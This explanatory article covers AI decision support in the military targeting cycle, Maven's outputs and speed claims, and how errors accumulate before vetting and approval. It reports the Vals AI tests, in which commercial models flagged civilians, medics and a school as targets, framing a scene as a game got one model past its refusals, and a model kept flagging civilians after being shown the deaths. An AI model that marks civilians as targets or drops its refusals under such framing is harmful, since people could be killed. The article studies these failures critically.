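# Explaining and tracing AI outputs in military targeting before the decision to use force

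## The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

Military targeting is the work of deciding what to act against in a war, in what order and by what means. A target can be a building, a piece of equipment, a person, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network. Analysts look for things that matter to an enemy and describe them in files. Planners, lawyers and commanders then review the files, dropping some candidates and putting others forward. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as searching imagery and ranking candidates. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, link policymakers' growing interest in such software to its reported use by Israel in Gaza and by Russia and Ukraine in their war.

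The software discussed here produces claims, for instance that a certain building stores ammunition. It does not fire weapons itself, and people later in the targeting cycle decide whether to act on its claims. How well they can judge a claim depends on the steps it went through before it reached them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out that route for US forces, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) does so for the alliance. Both divide the work into six phases, which together they call the joint targeting cycle. "Joint" means that several armed services take part. The phases overlap, and staffs often work on several at once.

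NATO and US doctrine define a target differently. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group that some capability could affect. The US definition is narrower, covering an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. The United States has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

### From aims to a list

In phase 1 the joint force commander, who commands all the services' units in an operation, turns political direction into objectives and guidance. The guidance sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and it names anyone who may validate targets or approve the final list on the commander's behalf. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments sit, also approves the "target sets", the broad enemy systems from which individual targets may come. Nobody has named individual targets yet,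 but analysts use the guidance to decide what to look for, and whoever configures a search tool works from the same priorities.

Intelligence staff and specialists called targeteers are mainly responsible for Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, with help from national agencies. They start with a whole system, such as air defence, and break it down into its components, then into single targets and the parts each target needs to function. They open an electronic folder for every possible target to hold its intelligence, planning and legal information. As they add information to the folder, the target moves through a series of lists.

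| US list | What a place on it means |
|---|---|
| Target development nominations | The entity meets basic criteria but needs more work |
| Candidate target list | Staff are still developing the target and nobody has validated it |
| Joint target list or restricted target list | The target has passed validation; the restricted list adds limits on how forces may act against it |
| Target nomination list | An organisation, usually the air, land or maritime component, proposes action in a set period |
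| Joint integrated prioritized target list | The joint force commander has approved the target and its rank |

NATO's lists are similar to these. Both doctrines also include a separate no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

The hardest judgement in this phase concerns a target's function. A sensor can measure a building's size, shape, heat and position, but what goes on inside must usually be inferred, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that functional characteristics are often difficult to discern. When an image classifier labels a roof "depot", it infers the building's use from its appearance, and the label alone does not show how far that inference goes beyond the evidence.

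Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Staff in the component commands, including "weaponeers" who calculate how much damage each weapon would do, match means to the target's weak points. They discard options that are not feasible and estimate the effects of the rest, including collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. NATO normally uses the American method to estimate collateral damage. Under US doctrine, the resulting casualty figures cannot alone determine whether a strike goes ahead. The figures also depend on the information in the target folder. If the folder describes an occupied building as empty, the casualty estimate will be too low even if staff calculate it carefully. NATO completes the most detailed stage of target development and produces its draft priority list in this phase, whereas US staffs compile theirs at the end of phase 2.

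### From the list to the attack

In phase 4, component planners assign aircraft, units and munitions to targets. Target folders are long, so targeteers condense each into a brief. Planners then present a recommended plan to the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or changes the draft list. The components then receive their orders. In NATO, the approved list is itself a formal order to engage.

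In phase 5, the units that will carry out the mission plan it in detail. They check again whether the target is at the location recorded in its file and whether striking it still serves the commander's objectives. They must also have positive identification, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty about both the location and the function of a valid military objective. For targets planned in advance, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the steps at this stage "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though a check can still lead to a change or cancellation.

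In phase 6, assessment, intelligence and operations staff estimate what the attack achieved, including the damage and how the weapon performed, and recommend whether to strike again. NATO's assessment also covers progress towards the campaign's objectives and includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. The findings inform the next round of targeting. They may do little to expose a wrong identification, because a photograph of a collapsed roof shows damage but is poor evidence of what the building was used for.

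According to public accounts, militaries use decision support software mainly in target development and capabilities analysis, before the commander's approval in phase 4, and in execution, after it.

### Why the final decision rests on earlier ones

The final decision to use force is the approval to engage a particular target. NATO calls the power to give this approval "target engagement authority" and lets commanders delegate that power where their own orders permit. For a planned target, the approval comes with the priority list in phase 4, subject to the last checks before the attack. For a target that turns up during operations, the approval comes in phase 5.

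Blanchard and Bruun, who use a simplified cycle of four phases, place the use of force in mission execution but trace the decision to the setting of aims and the development of targets as well. Suppose that software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as an arms depot. The first entry in the target folder reads "possible depot, from imagery". An analyst looks at the image, agrees, and shortens the entry to "arms depot". The weaponeer picks a munition suited to stored explosives, and someone else estimates the civilian harm, assuming that only soldiers work inside. The brief that reaches the commander gives the warehouse one line. Someone else decided weeks earlier that the building was an arms depot, so the commander considers only whether destroying it is worth the risk to the houses nearby.

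The doctrine has safeguards against this. Mission planners are supposed to have direct access to detailed target information and to the component's reasons for nominating the target. Intelligence agencies should get a second chance to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if much time has passed since validation. But the first safeguard depends on someone having reasons to record, and if the nomination rests on a classifier's score and an analyst's cursory approval, there may be very little to pass on.

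### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff plan action against known targets, often over days or weeks. Some targets have a fixed time of attack, while others are "on call", meaning a plan exists and forces wait for the right moment or for the target to appear.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity. These include known targets that nobody selected for the current period and things that nobody expected to find. The work normally falls within the current 24 hours of operations, and when a missile launcher is about to drive away it may have to fit into minutes. US doctrine breaks it into six steps:

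1. Find: sensors or people detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: staff establish its position and identity.
3. Track: sensors keep it in view.
4. Target: staff validate it, check restrictions such as the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and choose a means of attack, and the responsible commander approves the engagement.
5. Engage: the order goes out and the unit acts on it.
6. Assess: a first look at the result.

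A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out most of this sequence itself, with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to intelligence for dynamic and deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know dynamic targets in less detail before the attack. For "time-sensitive" targets, which a commander has marked as urgent and especially important, NATO notes that success may require accepting more risk. The two kinds of targeting overlap, since staffs plan on-call targets through deliberate targeting but units usually strike them through dynamic targeting.

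Deliberate targeting gives people time to check a machine's output, but its origin can be obscured as staff copy it from one product to the next. Dynamic targeting is faster, so the output may reach the person who decides almost straight from the sensor, still recognisable as a machine's estimate but with very little time for anyone to test it.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

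A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to people who decide. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish systems that describe (by filtering or flagging information), predict (for example, where enemy troops will move) and prescribe a course of action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Decision support systems can be used in several phases of the targeting cycle, but autonomous weapons are used only in the execution phase.

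The two kinds of system also differ in how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can kill people at once, whereas the same error in a decision support system harms nobody until a person acts on it. That is a real protection, but its strength depends on what the person does. The software can shape an attack well before then, by flagging one building to an analyst and not another, by placing a candidate near the top of a queue, or by supplying the description that everyone later works from. If the person at the end approves whatever arrives, the two kinds of system differ little in practice, even though a human formally made the decision.

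### Explaining, tracing and relying on an output

An output is *explicable* if someone can truthfully tell its users why the system gave it, in terms they can check. Many authors call this explainability. A plausible explanation does not make an output explicable if it doesn't match what the system did.

*Traceability* is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model version and human actions behind it, and forward to every decision that used it. A provenance record is the stored account of where a piece of information came from and what people or software did to it.

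*Vetting* means checking whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, current and sufficient. In US doctrine it is optional and intended for targets at high risk of being misdescribed. NATO removed the term from the 2021 edition of its doctrine on the grounds that vetting is a national responsibility, but its intelligence staff assess accuracy under the heading "quality control".

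*Validation* means checking whether a vetted target serves the commander's aims and may lawfully be attacked. NATO's version also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources. The US text makes vetting optional but describes validation as a check on vetted targets. If vetting is skipped, a board could make a sound legal judgement about attacking an arms depot when the building is actually a flour store.

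*Justified reliance* means acting on a recommendation when one has adequate grounds to think it correct in the case at hand. A system's good record elsewhere can be part of those grounds. Being right by luck is not enough. The law of war separately requires feasible precautions, which are the practicable steps to verify a target and spare civilians.

Explicability and traceability are easy to confuse, but an output can be traceable and still unexplained. In the warehouse example, suppose a complete record identifies the three satellite images the software used, their dates, the model version, the score it gave and the analyst who accepted the result. A reviewer can open the images and may find that the newest is fourteen months old. If engineers later find a fault in that model version, staff can identify every other target that depended on it. Yet nobody can tell the reviewer whether the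 score came from crates in the yard or from a roof shape that half the district's grain stores share.

Now suppose the system's developers have shown what raised the score, and the folder lists these factors in plain words: covered lorries at night, guards at the gate and an earth bank around the yard. A reviewer can challenge this explanation, for example by asking how many ordinary businesses post guards in wartime. But the folder has no link to the images, no dates and no model version. The lorries may have come last week or two years ago, and an analyst may have attached the entry to the wrong one of two neighbouring buildings. The output is explained but untraceable, and if someone discovers a mistake, nobody can find the other files it was copied into.

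Even if both defects were repaired, the warehouse could be a food store whose owner moves flour after dark because the roads are safer then. The reviewer could find that out only with evidence from outside the system, such as a recent report from someone who had been through the gate.

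## What AI systems produce in each phase, and how accurate it is

The target folder first listed the warehouse as a "possible depot, from imagery". An entry like that can be based on several kinds of machine output, from a box around a roof to a paragraph arguing that an attack would be lawful. Each kind fails differently, so a good test result for one is weak evidence that the others are accurate. The Maven Smart System, the main US platform for AI-assisted targeting, produces most of these kinds of output.

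### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the name of both a project and a software platform. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trains computer-vision models, software that finds and labels objects in pictures. According to Defense One (2025), it began as a small programme for Air Force special operations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took it over about five years later. Staff see the models' results alongside other intelligence on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the US software company Palantir.

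Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work. In that broadcast, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, compared the platform to "Google Earth for war". Users see a map of white dots, each with coordinates, an elevation, a description and a friend-or-foe label. She said the platform had more than 25,000 accounts in spring 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon awarded Palantir $513 million in 2024 to widen access at its commands worldwide, and that the Army bought another $795 million of licences the following May.

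More than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). In the war against Iran, they included radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Many narrow vision models search the imagery. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, notes that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that in 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine. Maven's accuracy therefore depends on which model made the detection and where.

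Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, came later. In March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk" and moved to replace Claude with OpenAI's technology, according to BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a republished Bloomberg story, cites a BBC report that Anthropic's models are no longer on defence platforms, except for some intelligence uses. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made deals this year to supply models for classified work, but those deals don't show whose model Maven now uses. Maven's language model has probably changed since early 2026, so claims from that time about the system's speed or quality may no longer apply.

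### The outputs in order

| Output | Usual input | Form | What can drop out on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Satellite, drone or radar image | Box, label, score | Score, image date, second-best label |
| Track or identity | Repeated detections, signals, online accounts | Line on a map, or a person linked to a phone or account | Gaps in the track, weak links between sources |
| Target nomination | Detections, tracks, intelligence reports | Map point with a description | Which sources agree and which repeat one another |
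| Priority ranking | Nominations and the commander's criteria | Ordered list | Weights, narrow margins, items below the cut |
| Weapon or course of action | Target, available units and munitions | Ranked options | Assumptions, discarded options |
| Civilian-harm estimate | Weapon, building type, expected occupants | Number or range | The range, the source of the occupancy figure |
| Summary or legal draft | Documents and a user's instructions | Prose | The source of each sentence, contrary reports |

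The last column lists weak points in this kind of work. It is not a record of losses in one particular system.

A detector returns a box around each object it finds, a label, and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Staff or developers set a threshold, and only boxes that score above it reach the map. If the map shows only dots, an object that scored 0.51 looks the same as one that scored 0.99. The list of labels matters as much as the score. Manson describes an early stage when Microsoft found finer categories too hard and reduced its labels to two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, sometimes using as few as three pixels. One of the military's aims had been to tell men, women and children apart, and a model whose only label for all of them was "person" could not help with that.

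Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it.

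Software produces tracks by joining observations made at different times or by different sensors. For example, it may treat a lorry seen at two in the morning and a lorry seen at four as the same lorry. It produces identities in a similar way, by joining a person, a phone and an online account. Each join is a guess, but users can't see that once the map shows a continuous line.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of language models on tactical intelligence tasks. In one test, models had to work out which accounts on several social platforms belonged to the same person. It consisted of 200 tasks built from invented posts, and the median task was about 37,000 words long. A human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read that much, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about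 11 minutes. In another test, models had to work out where 6,000 photographs were taken from the images alone. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of a geography game on a similar but not identical task. It placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre of the correct location.

A third test asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of posts. The lowest median error was 20.1 kilometres. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 users within a kilometre, but Anthropic judged 23 of those results to be mostly luck, because the model had picked a city centre and the user happened to live near it. The predicted location alone doesn't show whether a result was lucky. Anthropic also notes that its tests don't closely resemble locating a position in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield.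 The models are good at narrowing a search, but an error of 20 kilometres is far too large for choosing between two buildings.

Detections and tracks become nominations when staff or software attach a military description and propose the object as a target. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, Maven then moves a formally identified target through a pipeline and recommends strike options, weapons and ranked courses of action, which a human officer reviews. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, by the blogger benvanroo, lists six steps from US exercises: identify things of interest, locate them, filter to lawful targets, prioritise, assign to firing units, and fire. As of 2024, Maven could perform four of them.

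A ranking depends on weights that someone derived from the commander's guidance, and the targets in fourth and fifth place may have nearly equal scores. More importantly, a high rank is not evidence that the target's description is correct. A warehouse described as an ammunition store may rank high only because ammunition stores matter to the campaign. A weapon recommendation is not evidence either, because it assumes the description is correct.

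Civilian-harm estimates give a number, or a range that is reduced to a single number in the brief. The accuracy of that number is a separate question from whether the harm is acceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) addresses acceptable harm by having language models pick targets in simulated conflicts. It measures how often they choose civilian or dual-use targets and how many simulated civilian casualties they tolerate. These measures don't test whether a model can accurately estimate how many people live in a house.

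Summaries and legal drafts are the outputs least likely to look like a machine's estimate, because they are usually written in confident prose with no score attached. BISI writes that Maven reportedly evaluates the legal grounds for strikes before it presents options. A different Pentagon tool, the chatbot GenAI.mil, has produced an example of such prose. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* reported in December 2025 that a user described to the chatbot a commander who orders a second missile at two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal", and a military source who tried a similar prompt got a similar answer. However, the user had supplied the facts, which are usually in doubt in targeting.

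### Five thousand targets a day

The best-known figure about Maven is for its speed. According to GZERO Media, which draws on Manson, it could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Other accounts of her reporting differ on what was counted. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a WIRED excerpt from her book, writes that American forces went from "hitting" fewer than a hundred targets a day to a thousand, then 5,000, and attributes the figures to NGA officials. *Point, click, destroy* traces the last figure to one unnamed NGA official, who spoke of identifying and hitting that many.

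*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The 5,000 figure therefore makes more sense as a capacity to handle candidate targets than as a rate of attack. The first day's total also doesn't show how much the software contributed, because staffs can prepare target lists long before a war starts. Manson herself cautions that AI does not account for all of the thousand targets struck that day.

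Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim in a television interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about a thousand targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the Iran war. By those figures, output per person rose more than a thousandfold. Sankar's company sells the product he was describing, and the comparison holds only if the one person did the same work as the earlier planners, including the checking.

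There is reason to doubt that. Reviewing 5,000 candidates a day at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work daily, or about a hundred eight-hour shifts. Manson describes an army artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item, and a count of processed targets includes items accepted this way.

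### What an accuracy figure measures

An accuracy percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are what the system says they are. *Recall* is the share of real items that the system finds. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other vehicles. In a region with 20 launchers and 100,000 other vehicles, it flags 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. It has classified 99.9 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, but its precision is about 15 per cent, because most of the vehicles it flags are not launchers.

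*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, claims it makes at 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Poor calibration can do more damage than poor accuracy, because users get no warning that an output may be wrong. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reported an example in 2021. Developers had trained an experimental recogniser to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time while showing 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong". A staff that kept only outputs above 80 per cent confidence would have kept most of the errors.

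Maven's first models had similar trouble in unfamiliar terrain. Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article. These figures show how far performance can fall when the terrain changes, but Manson warns that the early cases don't represent today's algorithms. She says the models began to improve markedly in 2022, when the United States used them to help Ukraine find Russian equipment.

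Before Maven, much drone footage went unwatched because there were too few analysts, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Software that searches this footage may find threats and civilians that nobody would otherwise have seen. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with locating objects faster, covering more images, and improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. Manson was told that US analysts were far better than the Ukrainians at finding mobile missile launchers in the war in Ukraine, and that in one case Ukrainian forces hit a suspected launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had passed on its position.

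Human performance is the right standard, since people misidentify targets too. But the NGA is judging its own programme, and its claim means little without knowing which objects, terrain and analysts were compared. A model can outperform people on average on familiar imagery but do much worse than them on unfamiliar terrain. The Ukrainian case is a single success reported by people involved in the effort. It shows that the process can be fast and useful, but calculating its precision would also require counting the points of interest that turned out to be false positives.

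### The Vals AI tests

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models and whose customers include parts of the US government, published tests of general-purpose models on military imagery in November 2026. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, names the researchers as Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov and says they tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked the models to mark possible targets or to report whether people were visible. They did not ask the models to decide on strikes, because the models usually refused such requests, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*.

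The first series consisted of nearly 400 simulations with drone images resembling the war in Ukraine. The researchers built about 200 camera views in 3D, made them more realistic with an image model, and added real footage from YouTube. The scenes contained civilians and civilian infrastructure, and some models repeatedly marked civilian vehicles, ambulances and medics treating the wounded as targets. Kimi K3.1 Pro picked at least one target in 79 per cent of trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent. GPT-6 Astra picked at least one in 6 per cent of trials, but in 92 per cent when the researchers told it that the scene came from a computer game.

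Astra's jump makes these rates hard to interpret as accuracy. The sentence about a game made Astra more likely to answer, but it can't have made it much worse at recognizing an ambulance. The low first figure therefore probably reflects refusals more than good recognition. The test measures both whether a model will do the task and whether it gets the answer right. That combination is useful to a company deciding how to restrain its public models, but an armed force that had arranged for a model to comply would want to measure only whether its answers were right.

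In the second series, the researchers showed the models synthetic images of civilians before and after strikes. Many models kept identifying civilians as military targets even when the images clearly showed that earlier answers had led to deaths and injuries. Claude Opus 5.5 replied that it would stop, but only after it had helped to pick out six people. Two were young children, and the other four were adults who were either civilians or troops giving themselves up.

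The third series used real satellite images, some as recent as 2025, of an area around Minab in southern Iran, including a school that a US strike hit in February 2026. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times under the ordinary prompt and 23 times when told that it was a game. OpenAI's models never selected it under the ordinary prompt, but three of them selected it 9, 11 and 13 times when told that it was a game. The difference between 22 and zero is too large to be due to chance. However, because all the trials concern one place, they measure how consistently a model misreads that place and can't show how often it would misread schools in general.

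NDTV reports that the researchers called their work "a simplified experiment". They tested commercial models, had no access to versions made for government, and left out doctrine, legal checks and human oversight. They also did not try to measure targeting accuracy under combat conditions. The results therefore give no error rate for Maven, whose detections come largely from specialised vision models. They are more relevant to cases where staff ask a general-purpose model to interpret an image or confirm a classification. Vals saw a more immediate danger in people using such models to label combat video in bulk as training data for other targeting systems, which would then learn any labelling mistakes.

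Anthropic replied that the examples clearly break its rules and that it bans users who do such things. It said the tests assess image recognition rather than any real military operation, and that new safeguards would be in place soon. OpenAI said it prohibits these uses of its public models and is developing further safeguards, while Google said it did not design its models for such purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. A Pentagon official declined to comment on an outside report but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs. Vals also found that Anthropic's models had become more prone to military targeting after the company revised its constitution, the document that guides their behaviour, in January 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about that finding.

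### Early Maven in Somalia

Test results don't show what happens once people act on the outputs. The monitoring group Airwars, working with The Intercept, examined this by counting civilian deaths. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson as reporting that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017 and that its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after.

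| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Most of the increase in deaths therefore accompanied the rise in strikes, and a smaller part accompanied a rise in deaths per strike. More strikes would fit Maven's aim of finding more targets faster, but a government that has decided to fight harder will also strike more, whatever software it uses.

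The US government had made that decision. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the article. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. The study has no comparison area that got the new rules but not the software, and nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven.

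Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. This is a fair reply to the advocates, but the same data are also consistent with Maven preventing some deaths while the looser rules caused more. Separating the two effects would require a record of whether a machine's output contributed to each strike. The US military may not always have such a record. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, an official said after a night of 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped to choose targets. The military later accepted that a strike that night had probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, but said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike.

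## How errors accumulate before the decision, and how vetting catches them

A wrong output harms someone only if every check between the sensor and the attack misses it. Some errors get through because nobody has time to look at them. Others get through careful checking because the checkers use the same evidence that caused the software's error, or because somebody has already left out the detail that would have made them doubt the output.

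An invented example shows how large these effects can be. An armed force uses a detector to search a region with 10,000 sites, including warehouses, workshops, farm compounds and schools. Only 200 serve a military purpose. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones, which would be a respectable test result. The flagged sites include the warehouse on the edge of town.

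### Rare targets among many civilian sites

The detector flags 180 of the 200 military sites. It also flags 196 of the 9,800 civilian sites, or 2 per cent. Of its 376 flags, 180 are correct, so its precision is 48 per cent and more than half the flagged sites are civilian. An officer who hears that the software "finds 90 per cent" and takes each flag to be 90 per cent certain has misunderstood the figure, which is the share of military sites that the software flags.

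The general formula is:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is recall, f is the false-flag rate (the share of civilian sites that the detector wrongly flags), and b is the base rate (the share of all sites that are military). In the example, r is 0.9, and f and b are both 0.02. The base rate varies by region, and changing it alone greatly changes the precision.

| Military sites among 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
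|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

A precision figure from a training range full of military vehicles therefore doesn't apply to a city. Even perfect recall, with every military site found, would raise the example detector's precision only to 51 per cent, whereas cutting its false-flag rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 79 per cent.

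The base rate can also fall during a war, as forces use up the targets they know best. A Washington Post investigation of the war in Gaza, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, found that Israel's military used AI tools to generate targets and keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list it had compiled over years. The military says human analysts make the final decisions. If fewer real targets remained among the places being searched, a larger share of the software's flags would have been wrong, even with no change in its test scores.

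The problem shrinks when most of what a sensor sees is military. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told the magazine that software for finding nearby civilians would not apply to the main targets in a war with China, such as a missile commander in a deeply buried headquarters. He has a point about an invasion fleet or an armoured column, where the base rate of military targets is high, but it applies much less to a warehouse in a town.

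### Several reports from one source

Staffs trust a claim more when several reports support it, and they are right to do so if the reports are independent. The gain is easiest to calculate in odds. Before the search, the odds that a given site is military are 1 to 49. The detector flags 90 per cent of military sites and 2 per cent of civilian ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45 (90 divided by 2). The odds become 45 to 49, which is again a probability of 48 per cent.

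Suppose two more reports describe the warehouse as a depot. Such reports appear for 95 per cent of military sites and 10 per cent of civilian ones, so each one multiplies the odds that the warehouse is military by 9.5. Together they raise the probability from 48 to about 99 per cent.

That multiplication is valid only if the reports' errors are independent, meaning that a civilian site that misled the detector is no more likely than any other civilian site to mislead the people behind the other two reports. If both reports merely restate the detector's flag, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 48 per cent, even though the folder still contains three entries.

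Copied reports can be hard to recognise. For example, an analyst enters "possible depot" in a database, a liaison officer passes the entry to an ally, and the ally's summary comes back a month later as foreign reporting. Sources can also share an error without copying each other. The same earth bank may mislead two analysts who study photographs taken on different days. A food store with guards at the gate could mislead both a satellite analyst and a passing informant.

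Repeated checks failed to catch the error that led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that none of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location, so consulting more of them would not have helped.

The same reasoning shows how much vetting helps. Suppose reviewers examine all 376 flags and keep 95 per cent of the true ones. Whether they reject the false ones depends on their evidence.

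| Evidence the reviewers use | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no vetting) | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| Independent of the detector's; they reject 90% of false flags | 171 | 20 | 90% |
| Misleading in the same way for half the false flags; they reject 50% | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| The detector's own source; they reject 10% | 171 | 176 | 49% |

In the last row, the reviewers may have worked just as hard as in the second. They looked at the same image the software had used, saw the same roof and agreed with the software's output. They removed 20 civilian sites and 9 military ones, which hardly improved the list. But its entries are now labelled "vetted", which makes the list more dangerous if anyone relies on that label.

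### Old data

A correct identification can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the independent vetting in the example relied on photographs a year old, and that each year one military site in ten closes, moves or passes into civilian use. Of the 171 true flags left after vetting, about 17 would be out of date, and precision would fall from 90 to about 81 per cent. With photographs three years old, it would be about 65 per cent. Some of the outdated sites would be empty, so an attack would waste a bomb, but others might have become clinics or homes.

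Retesting the detector would not reveal this error, because it classified the old images correctly. A second reviewer using the same archive would reach the same conclusion. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, the US strike on a school in Minab appears to have resulted from faulty historical data.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which sets out US rules for building and checking target folders, requires each command to limit how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once a target passes the limit, staff must notify the officer who validates targets, and the target comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. Before then, staff are supposed to keep monitoring each target, but they send it back for vetting only if they observe a significant change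 in what it does. If they miss a change, it does not lead to a new review until the target passes the limit, so a command that sets a long limit accepts more of these errors.

The dates in a folder can mislead. Every text entry carries a "date of last information", which the Joint Chiefs define as the day someone wrote or revised the entry. If an analyst today rewords a description based on a three-year-old photograph, the entry gets today's date. A careful reader could find the photograph's age by following the source references, but someone who only scans the dates would think the information was new.

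### Scores that turn into labels

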